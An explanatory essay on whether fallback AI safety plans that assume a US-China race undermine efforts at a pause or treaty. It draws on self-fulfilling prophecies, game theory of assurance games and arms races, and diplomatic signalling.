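# Can safety plans that assume racing make racing more likely?

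## What is the worry about safety plans that assume a race?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Many researchers, and lately some of the companies' own chief executives, think these systems are improving faster than anyone is learning to make them safe. The natural remedy would be for all the developers to slow down together, but companies are competing for customers and governments for power, and many people who worry about AI doubt that an agreement will ever come. Some of them write fallback plans, which set out how to limit the harm if the developers keep going.

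Critics think fallback plans can help cause the failure they are designed to handle. If enough respected people publish detailed plans for a world without an agreement, readers may decide that agreement is hopeless and stop working for it. Defenders reply that preparing for bad outcomes is sensible, and that a government with a fallback plan can take more risks to reach a deal.

### Races, pauses and treaties

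Rivals are in a race when they develop a technology faster, and with less caution, than each would choose if the others held back. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) instead define racing by motive, so that an actor races if its decisions about frontier AI serve mainly to reach AGI before others do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every kind of thinking.) An agreement to slow down would most help a company that would rather go slowly and hurries only because its competitors do. Such a company is in a race under the first definition, but perhaps not under the second.

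People disagree about whether the United States and China are in a race. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to be widely used across the economy and are not aiming for AGI.

A pause is a halt or deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development, by one developer or several together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the word only for a halt and wants something milder. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes "pacing", in which companies continue training models but take the time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. A treaty would bind governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted one in which a coalition led by the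 United States and China restricts the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research. They focus heavily on verification because the parties do not trust each other.

Greater restraint requires more parties to agree. Amodei's proposal has three steps. First, a single company can let outside evaluators work inside it without anyone else's agreement, and Anthropic has promised to do so. Second, companies in democratic countries could set common limits on the rate of progress, though some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would have to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones and check whether they were keeping to it.

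So far the agreements are thin and a long way from a pause. In late September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies involved were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up those terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The US and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also counts 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings on AI and security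 since October 2019.

### Four positions that people confuse

Arguments about "assuming a race" often go wrong because the phrase covers four different things.

One way to assume a race is to predict that it will happen or that agreement will fail. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, predicted in July that regulation would do little to restrain the rivalry between the United States and China (NIPP 2026). People can predict a race without wanting one. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues dreaded the race between the two countries that they described in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025.

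Someone can prepare for a race and still want everyone to show restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Developing such defences allows for the possibility that not everyone will show restraint.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends a race, which is different from assuming one. It states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum).

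Finally, an actor can make its restraint depend on what others do. On 6 December 2026, Amodei wrote in a post that the United States should not pause AI development unless China joins, according to *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models, raises the same issue between companies.

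These positions are hard to tell apart partly because one person can hold several at once. In that December post Amodei also put the chances of China joining at "very low", and added "but we should try". He was making a conditional offer, predicting that it would probably fail, and recommending the attempt anyway. The week before, he had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The worry about self-fulfilling plans applies to "infeasible", because that is a forecast about what other people will do. But he also called a pause undesirable, which is a judgement on the merits and would stand even if every rival offered to stop.

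Some measures are also hard to classify. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, which limit China's access to advanced AI technology. The controls could be preparation in case the talks fail. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list slowing down competitors as a priority for anyone who favours racing. A reader in Beijing cannot easily tell which purpose the controls are meant to serve.

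### The charge, link by link

Put as strongly as possible, the charge against fallback plans runs as follows.

1. A respected author publishes a plan whose premise is that agreement fails.
2. Readers come to think agreement less likely. This is a claim about belief.
3. They invest less in it. Researchers and funders move to other work, politicians spend their influence elsewhere, and a company or government that might have held back first decides against it. This is a claim about behaviour.
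4. Agreement becomes less likely. This too is a claim about behaviour, but the behaviour of the people whose consent an agreement needs.

The chain can also feed itself, since other people notice the falling investment and lower their own estimates in turn.

In this version of the charge, a plan does harm even if its author is sincere, the plan is technically good, and its pessimism was reasonable on the evidence at the time. The author also can't choose who reads it. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, pointed out that when American AI companies talk about a winner-take-all contest to impress Washington, China is listening too. She thought such talk creates "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition".

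Werner, though, was criticizing lobbying rhetoric. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related argument about racing itself, that a country that races may falsely convince its rival that mutual restraint was never possible. Neither argument is about fallback plans, which set out what to do if talks fail. A critic who extends the charge to those plans has to hold that "if the talks fail, do this" influences readers in roughly the same way as "we must win".

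Someone can plan for a race without thinking one is likely, just as people buy fire extinguishers without expecting fires. But few people spend a year writing about a contingency they consider remote, so the effort put into a plan is some evidence that its author considers a race a real possibility. A reader who trusts the author can reasonably take that into account, though it tells less to a reader who already thought an agreement to avoid a race was unlikely.

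Even if these plans make people think a treaty is less likely, they may not change what people do. Someone who thinks the odds of a treaty have dropped from one in five to one in ten may still think it worth trying for, because the stakes are so high. Amodei's "but we should try" follows this reasoning. A pause also needs the consent of fairly few people, so discouraging a thousand researchers might matter less than discouraging one adviser to a president, unless those researchers would have worked out how to verify the treaty.

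### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies

The charge rests on an idea older than AI, the self-fulfilling prophecy, which is a prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on it. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) starts from a maxim by an earlier sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences."

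Merton's main illustration is an invented bank, the Last National Bank, which is solvent in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money, and others see the queue and join it because they fear being last. No bank keeps enough cash on hand to repay everyone at once, so the bank really does become insolvent. If nobody had believed the rumour, it would have survived for years. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

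He also gives an example much closer to the present subject, in which people in two countries believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each government answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce it. The people who predicted the war then cite it as proof that they were right.

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start. This is hard to apply to cases like an AI treaty, where there may be no fact, before anyone negotiates, about whether the two sides would have agreed. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) avoids this problem with a counterfactual test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different if the people concerned had believed something else. If so, the belief helped to produce the outcome; otherwise, the forecast was simply correct. Biggs adds that in a true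 self-fulfilling prophecy, at least some of the participants misunderstand what happened and think their belief merely reflected the facts.

A race that would have happened anyway looks much the same to the people in it as one that happened because they expected it. Similarly, a bank can fail because it is insolvent or because its depositors expect it to fail. If talks on a pause collapse in 2027, both supporters and critics of fallback plans will feel vindicated, and the collapse will not settle who is right. To settle it, someone would have to show that the talks could have succeeded if people had been more hopeful.

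The bank is also an imperfect model because its depositors are many and anonymous, and every withdrawal drains it whatever the depositor's reasons. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and two leading governments, who can talk to one another and watch what the others do. Rumours therefore have less influence, though one party changing its mind matters more. Much also depends on whether each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too, a question that game models make precise.

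A prediction can also change people's behaviour so that it fails to come true. Merton calls this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote, though the more usual name now is self-defeating prophecy. Every deliberate warning is an attempt at one. *AI 2027* ended in human extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. According to the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people read it, including US Vice President J. D. Vance. Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, then published *AI 2040*, in which the two governments strike a deal, and called it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

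So the same forecast of a race might discourage one reader and alarm another into action. The reaction probably depends largely on whether readers think they can change the result. "There will be a race unless governments act" gives them a reason to act that "there will be a race" does not. Fallback plans sit uncomfortably between the two, because they assume, at least for the length of the plan, that efforts to prevent a race have failed. Warnings have the further problem that when one works, the person who gave it looks like an alarmist because the disaster never came.

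### Five ways a fallback plan could act

Changing people's forecasts is only one way in which a fallback plan could affect the chance of a race. There are at least five.

- The expectation effect is the chain above: a plan makes racing more likely by raising people's estimate that others will race.
- The signalling effect changes what rivals infer about the author's intentions. Chinese officials who read an American plan for coping without a treaty may conclude that the Americans do not want one.
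- Moral hazard is the tendency of protection against a bad outcome to weaken the motive to prevent it. A government that trusts its engineers to keep dangerous AI under control has less reason to make concessions in a negotiation.
- The diversion effect takes people, money or political effort away from seeking agreement. It needs no change of opinion, since a researcher who spends a year on the fallback cannot spend that year on verification.
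- The insurance effect makes agreement easier, because a party that is cheated loses less. A state that could cope with a rival's secret project can sign a treaty that it cannot perfectly verify.

Expectation, signalling, moral hazard and diversion all favour racing, and insurance favours agreement. Signalling can also favour agreement, because a plan that contains a believable promise to stop if the rival stops may reassure the rival. Moral hazard and diversion do not depend on the belief in step 2. Evidence that fallback plans leave readers' forecasts unchanged would therefore answer the usual form of the criticism, but it would not show that the plans are harmless.

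A single measure can have several of these effects. Governments now insure bank deposits, which has made runs like the one in Merton's story much rarer, because depositors who leave their money in the bank no longer risk losing everything. But economists have worried for decades that insured banks take bigger risks with that money.

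## When does expecting a race produce one?

Expecting a race can help to produce one only if an AI developer's best choice depends on what it expects other developers to do. A depositor at Merton's Last National Bank faces this kind of choice, because withdrawing makes sense only if many other people are about to do the same. Someone in a burning house doesn't, because they should leave whatever the neighbours do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices like the depositor's, can show how much expectations about other people matter.

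### How one number changes the game

Two players, which could be governments or companies, each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one player, on an arbitrary scale. The same values apply to the other player.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player pauses | a = 10 | b = 0 |
| Player races | c = 8 | d = 4 |

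A joint pause is the best outcome here. Racing alone is worth a little less, because a winner who hurried may have built something it can't control. The worst outcome is to pause while the rival races. So a player who is sure the rival will pause does better by pausing too (10 against 8), and a player who is sure the rival will race does better by racing (4 against 0). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, a joint pause and a joint race, in which neither player gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

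Players are seldom sure, though. Suppose a player thinks the rival will pause with probability p. On average, pausing is then worth pa + (1 − p)b and racing is worth pc + (1 − p)d. The two are equal at

p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The trust threshold, p*, is the lowest probability of the rival pausing at which pausing is the better choice. A player loses d − b by pausing when the rival races, and a − c by racing when the rival pauses. With the numbers in the table, p* is 4 / (2 + 4), or two thirds.

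The expectation effect appears in its simplest form when the player's confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.6. At 0.7, pausing is worth 7 and racing 6.8, so the player pauses. At 0.6, pausing is worth 6 and racing 6.4, so the player races, even though the technology and the player's preferences haven't changed. If the rival loses confidence too, they both race and get 4 each when they could have had 10 each.

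The same loss of confidence does not change the choice of a player who starts at 0.95 or at 0.5. A fallback plan that made everyone ten percentage points less confident about a treaty would change the choices only of players already close to the threshold.

If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, perhaps because the winner gains lasting military superiority, beliefs about the rival no longer affect the choice. At a confidence of 0.7 that the rival will pause, racing is worth 9.6 and pausing 7. At 0.6, racing is worth 8.8 and pausing 6. Even if the rival is certain to pause, racing is worth 12 and pausing 10. The formula gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Both sides race and get 4, although each would get 10 if both paused. Expecting the rival to race therefore doesn't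 make racing more likely in this game, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, would make it less likely.

Expecting a race can even prevent one. Suppose that racing alone is the best outcome, but two racers do so much damage that each would rather have let the other win. In this game, called chicken, a player who expects the rival to race should hold back. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, modeled military conflict and found that aggression encourages aggression if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression makes the other side more cautious. People who fear an AI race usually think that moving first would bring a large advantage and that the damage could be enormous, so it isn't obvious whether expecting a race would make them race or hold back.

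### How small doubts spread

In the example, confidence fell by ten points for no stated reason. Most doubts about a rival are smaller than that, but economists have found ways that small doubts can grow.

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies players who each see the payoffs with a slight error. The same idea applies to the table if each government has only its own estimate of what a joint pause is worth. A government whose estimate is below 8 will race whatever it expects its rival to do, because racing alone is worth 8. A government whose estimate is just above 8 would like to pause. But its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so there is roughly an even chance that the rival's estimate is below 8 and the rival will race. At even odds, pausing is worth a little over 4 and racing is worth 6, so this government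 races as well. A government with a slightly higher estimate expects this and races too. The same reasoning holds up to an estimate of 12, where pausing at even odds is worth 6, the same as racing.

In the table a joint pause is worth 10, so both governments race, even though each can see almost exactly how good a pause would be. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that as the errors shrink to zero, players in two-by-two games must choose the risk-dominant action. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Global Games* (2024) describe this as roughly the best response to a uniform belief, which here means thinking the rival equally likely to pause or race. Racing is therefore risk-dominant in a symmetric game like this one whenever the trust threshold is above one half.

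I would not expect a real government to reason through dozens of steps about what its rival thinks it thinks.

Two governments that talk regularly can also compare their estimates, and a precise enough public signal can make both outcomes possible again. So the result is more useful for identifying which outcome is fragile than for predicting which one will occur.

When a signal is public, everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want to be right about the world and also to act as others act. They rely on public information more than its accuracy justifies, because it helps them guess what others will do. If α is the precision of the public signal, β the precision of each person's private signal, and r the importance of matching others, the public signal gets a weight of α / (α + β(1 − r)). When the two signals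 are equally precise and r is one half, people give the public signal two thirds of the weight, although its accuracy alone would justify only half.

A famous author's plan for a world without a treaty could therefore move people further than the same argument in a private memo. But a hopeful public statement would get the same extra weight, and any public statement gets it only if decision-makers know that their counterparts have seen it too. Economists disagree about how much harm this extra weight does. Morris and Shin found that more public information can leave people worse off when they have good private sources. Lars Svensson disputed this in a reply subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*.

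*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments deciding whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, which can include political and moral costs, but not the other's. Almost all governments would prefer that neither side build. A few, the committed racers, have such low costs that they will build whatever the other side does.

An example with invented numbers shows how a few committed racers can lead every government to build. Suppose that a government loses 100 if it stays unarmed while its rival builds, that it gains 1 if it builds alone, and that the cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. Only the 2 per cent of governments with costs below 1 are committed racers. But a 2 per cent chance of losing 100 makes building worthwhile for governments with costs up to about 3, so 6 per cent build. That frightens those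 with costs up to about 7 into building, which raises the share to 14 per cent. The next steps take it to 29, 60 and then 100 per cent. Every government builds, even though they all know that 98 per cent of them would rather neither side built.

This is an extreme case of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. It depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, which is that F(c) × d is at least c at every level of cost c. Here F(c) is the share of governments whose cost of arming is at most c, and d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. Roughly, there must be enough governments up to each level of cost that fear of them leads governments at the next level to arm too.

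The condition can easily fail. If nearly all governments have high costs of arming, the fear stops spreading before it reaches them. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their result with an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, which had only two kinds of state, greedy and security-seeking. In that model, the presence of a few greedy states gave the others no reason to arm. The spiral also can't happen if both sides know what one of them wants, so a government whose aims are clear can help stop it, even if its rival is secretive.

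### What talk can and cannot repair

If a race stems from doubt about what the other side wants, declaring peaceful intentions may not prevent it. Each side benefits if the other holds back, whatever it plans to do itself, so even a government that means to race has good reason to call itself peaceful. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes communication especially difficult in a stag hunt.

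Baliga and Sjöström confirmed that simple honesty doesn't prevent an arms race. If the tougher half of governments announced themselves as hawks and the gentler half as doves, a race would be certain. They then found a less obvious arrangement that works. Ordinary governments, which have little desire to arm, say "dove". Committed racers also say "dove", to keep their rivals unarmed. Governments in between say "hawk", because they most want to know what the other side will do. If both sides say "hawk", neither builds, since each has learned that the other is tough but not committed to racing. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", ordinary governments don't build.

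When committed racers are rare enough, exchanging messages can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, even though sending them has no direct consequences and binds nobody. But an ordinary government sometimes trusts a committed racer and ends up unarmed against it. Baliga and Sjöström show that any arrangement based on talk must carry this risk if it makes an arms race less than certain. Their example of a committed racer posing as peaceful is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one and did not intend to keep his word.

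Talk can't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side already knows that the other wants to race. It also fails if moving first is such a large advantage that most governments would strike even against a peaceful rival. And there is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores talk. So the unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts could be very valuable or nearly worthless, depending on how likely each side thinks it is that the other is committed to racing. The model also has only two speakers, while in reality companies and people who write fallback plans send messages too.

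### Which game is AI?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave an early answer in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which models teams competing to build powerful AI, each deciding how much safety to give up for speed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues describe it in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) as the first formal account of an AI race to the bottom. Knowing too much about a rival's progress made teams skimp on safety, and adding teams could be expected to make restraint harder. In the model, the harm from a catastrophe could not exceed the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues find only two of their four possible outcomes in the model, one in which everyone is careful and one in which everyone rushes.

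Later authors argued that a catastrophe could do far more damage than that. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the same assumption as people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every kind of thinking) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a technology this powerful would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. They conclude that each state should prefer that nobody build it, and call this situation a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

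They do not assume that states care about humanity as a whole. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction would build it. If the chance of China building it were close to zero, the same government would have no reason to risk losing control.

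Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at the same game by revising a prisoner's dilemma. In the original version, each player gets 3 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They first lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring lasting dominance. With these values, a player should pause only if it is certain that its rival will. Finally, they raise the value of a mutual pause to 5, because cooperation has benefits of its own. A player should then pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above one third. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no real rival is certain to do so.

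Katzke and Futerman's threshold is lower still, at one ninth, if two payoffs in their printed table are swapped. Those payoffs seem to be reversed, because as printed they make restraint the better choice even against a racer, which contradicts the text. Neither paper's numbers come from measurement, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on theirs beyond how they rank the outcomes.

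Roussel and colleagues went further and calculated when each game arises. Their model has two states and four variables:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, counts a safe victory as 1. If C is 3, losing control is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.
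- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chance of winning.

In the model, each state either pauses, which is assumed to be perfectly safe, or races, which improves its chance of winning but brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The 15 per cent is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction is often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in one large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

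The variables combine to produce four "worlds".

| World | What each state prefers | Result | Do beliefs about the rival matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both fear catastrophe too much to race | Both pause | No |
| Preemption | Both fear the rival's victory more than catastrophe | Both race | No |
| Trust | Each would pause if it were sure the other would | Both pause or both race | Yes |
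| Subversion | The leader prefers safety, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake | The leader pauses and the laggard races | No |

Expectations matter most in Trust because it is the only world with two stable outcomes. Its boundaries follow from the formulas in the paper's appendix. Suppose that the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins about 82 per cent of the time, and Trust covers values of C from about 1.6 to 8.9. Whatever they expect of each other, both states race if C is below that range and pause if it is above.

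Within Trust, the threshold depends heavily on C. At a C of 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent confident that its rival will. The threshold falls to 48 per cent at a C of 3 and 13 per cent at a C of 6. A fall in confidence from 70 to 60 per cent would change a state's choice only if it put C between about 2.2 and 2.5. That is a small part of the range, so even in the world where expectations matter most, a modest change in them often has no effect.

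The range of C that Trust covers can also shrink. If σ doubles to 0.2, Trust runs only from about 0.8 to 2.2, and at any higher C both states pause whatever they expect. The range also shrinks when one state pulls ahead. If σ is 0.1 and the front-runner would have a 73 per cent chance of winning if both followed the same policy, Trust runs from about 2.8 to 4.3. For a wide range of C above that, the front-runner would pause whatever it expected, and the laggard would follow. Pessimism about the rival is therefore most dangerous when the two states are nearly level and think they know what it takes to win.

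Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing. As evidence that people increasingly fear losing control, they cite expert statements, opinion polls and government action, such as the declaration 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. This evidence shows concern, but it does not show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory. If the United States and China are in Preemption today, they would race anyway, so a fallback plan cannot make them race by lowering their trust in each other.

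The agreement between these papers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Dung co-wrote both *Against racing to AGI* and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and two of his co-authors on the second paper work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. This doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but it does mean that much of the case for treating AI as an assurance game comes from a small group of people who already favour restraint. A model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon at RAND, a US research organisation, allows for both games. Roussel and colleagues report that it accounts for the returns states earn on AI before anyone reaches AGI, and for their beliefs about its costs and timing.

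### Where the models are weakest

All these models treat a country as one person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also has to win elections, which can favour policies that hurt the country in the long run. A plan that discourages treaty supporters inside a government might therefore change that government's policy without changing its view of China.

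The more developers there are, the harder it is to trust that all of them will pause. Suppose a developer needs two-to-one odds that everyone else will pause, as in the first table, and has four rivals who decide independently. It must then think each rival about 90 per cent likely to pause. In practice, companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and one prominent defection or promise could change the estimates of all the rest.

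Another simplification is that each side chooses once. In practice, a government that pauses and catches its rival cheating after two months can resume development. If this raised the value of pausing against a racer from 0 to 3 in the first table, the trust threshold would fall from two thirds to one third. A good fallback could also raise this value. Katzke and Futerman hope for verification, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets each side see whether the other is complying. They also note that a credible promise to pause if the rival does would be enough to get the rival to pause. Amodei's position that the United States should pause only if China joins has this form, and it avoids the worst payoff as long as each side can check on the other.

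Beliefs can matter even in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated, because each side can hold back as long as the other does and retaliate if the other stops. But if the winner of a race would dominate everyone else for good, the loser may never get a chance to retaliate.

The payoffs are the weakest part of the model. Whether a government's beliefs about its rival matter at all depends on how it ranks the four outcomes, and how much they matter depends on the size of the payoffs, which nobody has measured. If racing alone were worth 9.9 instead of 8 in the first table, the game would still be an assurance game, but a government would have to be more than 98 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back became the better choice. Few governments trust a rival that much, so in practice most would race, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

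Whether decision-makers choose to race also depends on how dangerous they think AI is, rather than the actual danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An official who does so expects almost no harm from losing control and will want to race whatever China does. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who do see the danger might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

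A fallback plan can change this judgement as well as the reader's trust in the rival. Suppose an official puts C at 2 in Roussel and colleagues' model and thinks the rival is 70 per cent likely to pause. The threshold is 79 per cent, so the official favours racing. The official then reads a plan that is pessimistic about a treaty but vividly describes what could go wrong. Confidence in the rival drops to 60 per cent, but C rises to 3 and the threshold falls to 48 per cent, so the official now favours a pause. A plan that was just as pessimistic about the treaty but made the danger look manageable would have strengthened the official's preference for racing.

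## Does preparing for failure signal an intention to race?

A fallback plan also has foreign readers. Officials in a rival country may care little about its technical merits and a great deal about whether the country that produced it intends to race. The plan can influence their view of that intention (the signalling effect) even if nobody at home takes it seriously.

In a 1903 British army memorandum, W. G. Nicholson considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never mentioned the case where neither did. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that this omission strongly biased the analysis. A Russian who obtained the memo could not have told whether Nicholson thought mutual restraint was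 impossible or just hadn't considered it. Fallback plans leave out the same case on purpose, and a foreign reader has the same trouble working out why.

### When a precaution looks like a threat

States find it harder than individuals do to protect themselves without alarming others, which is the core of the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and seize their colonies, whatever the British intended.

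Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. If they do look different, peaceful states can protect themselves without frightening each other, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted that anyone could draw this line, since whether a weapon looked defensive depended on which end of it you faced. Jervis accepted that many cases are unclear. A line of forts can't be used to invade, but anti-aircraft missiles also seem purely defensive, and Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

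Much of an AI fallback plan resembles the missiles more than the forts. Methods for keeping a dangerous AI system under control reduce the chance of disaster, but they also make the system more useful to an army. Better protection against model theft stops criminals and spies, but it also helps a racing country keep its lead. A rival can't infer much about a country's intentions from either measure.

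Two standard accounts of how rivals end up in conflict lead to opposite advice. In the spiral model, as Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes it, states that want only security can still fuel competition by reacting to each other, so they should reassure one another and hold back. In the deterrence model, conflict comes when an aggressor thinks its opponent is weak, so a peaceful state should make its strength and preparations obvious. Someone who accepts the spiral model would want a fallback plan to be kept private or accompanied by reassurances, while someone who accepts the deterrence model would want the rival to read it and conclude that cheating on an agreement would gain little.

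Each model is dangerous in the wrong situation. Jervis thought British leaders in the 1930s had learned the lesson of the First World War too well, and so treated Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances. The opposite mistake is to assume that one's own innocence is obvious, and so to take a rival's alarm as evidence of guilt. Jervis found this mistake in a 1949 Senate hearing, where Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, testified that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors, and that any country that objected should remember the biblical saying about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them.

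Jervis argued that a hunter in a stag hunt who voices suspicion of the others makes them more likely to fear that he will desert, and so more likely to desert themselves. He advised a state that wants cooperation to show that it expects the other side to cooperate, whereas a fallback plan shows that it has doubts. But he also advised such a state to play down how much it would lose if the other side cheated, so that the other side need not fear a pre-emptive move. A good fallback plan fits that advice well because it reduces the loss.

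### What a document can prove

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. Such a message can still be informative. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, traces the standard result to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. Between rivals, though, a peaceful declaration proves little, because a rival that intended to race would make one too.

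A costly signal is an action that a state with different intentions would be less willing to take. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader can tie hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for breaking, or sink costs by spending money up front, for instance on mobilizing troops. The two often go together, and Slantchev argued that military moves do both. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs, which a state pays in stages, and reducible costs, which it may be able to lower later. In his experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs sometimes worked even when they were low.

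Fearon was mostly concerned with showing resolve, which is a separate problem from showing peaceful intentions. In the first game in the previous section, a joint race was worth 4 to each side and a joint pause 10. A government that wants a joint pause would gain 6 from a gesture that persuaded its rival to pause. But a government that values racing alone at 12 would gain 8 from the same gesture, because it could then race unopposed. Spending money alone can't show which kind a government is, since the one that wants to race would be willing to spend more.

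To be reassuring, a gesture has to hurt a racer more than a government that wants to pause. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that reassurance works between trustworthy states if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. His historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. In AI, the equivalent might be letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, or stopping a large training run for a month before the rival has promised anything. A racer would lose much of what it wanted by doing either.

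Other people's reactions can also make a statement credible. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models leaders who say they intend to cooperate, after which businesses make costly adjustments because they expect cooperation. If those adjustments are costly enough, others can believe a cooperative leader based on a statement alone.

By these standards, most of a fallback plan is a weak signal of intent. Writing "if talks fail, do this" takes a few months' work, and both a committed racer and a worried supporter of a treaty might do it. Some passages can be stronger signals. A government that publishes the exact conditions under which it would stop, and invites its legislature to hold it to them, has made it a little harder to back out.

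A plan's value as evidence also depends on who wrote it. A government can carry out its own plan, so a government plan with a budget and a responsible agency is good evidence of what that government would do if talks failed, but much weaker evidence that it wants them to fail. A foreign government can learn from a company's plan how that one developer might behave, but only as far as the company's own government allows.

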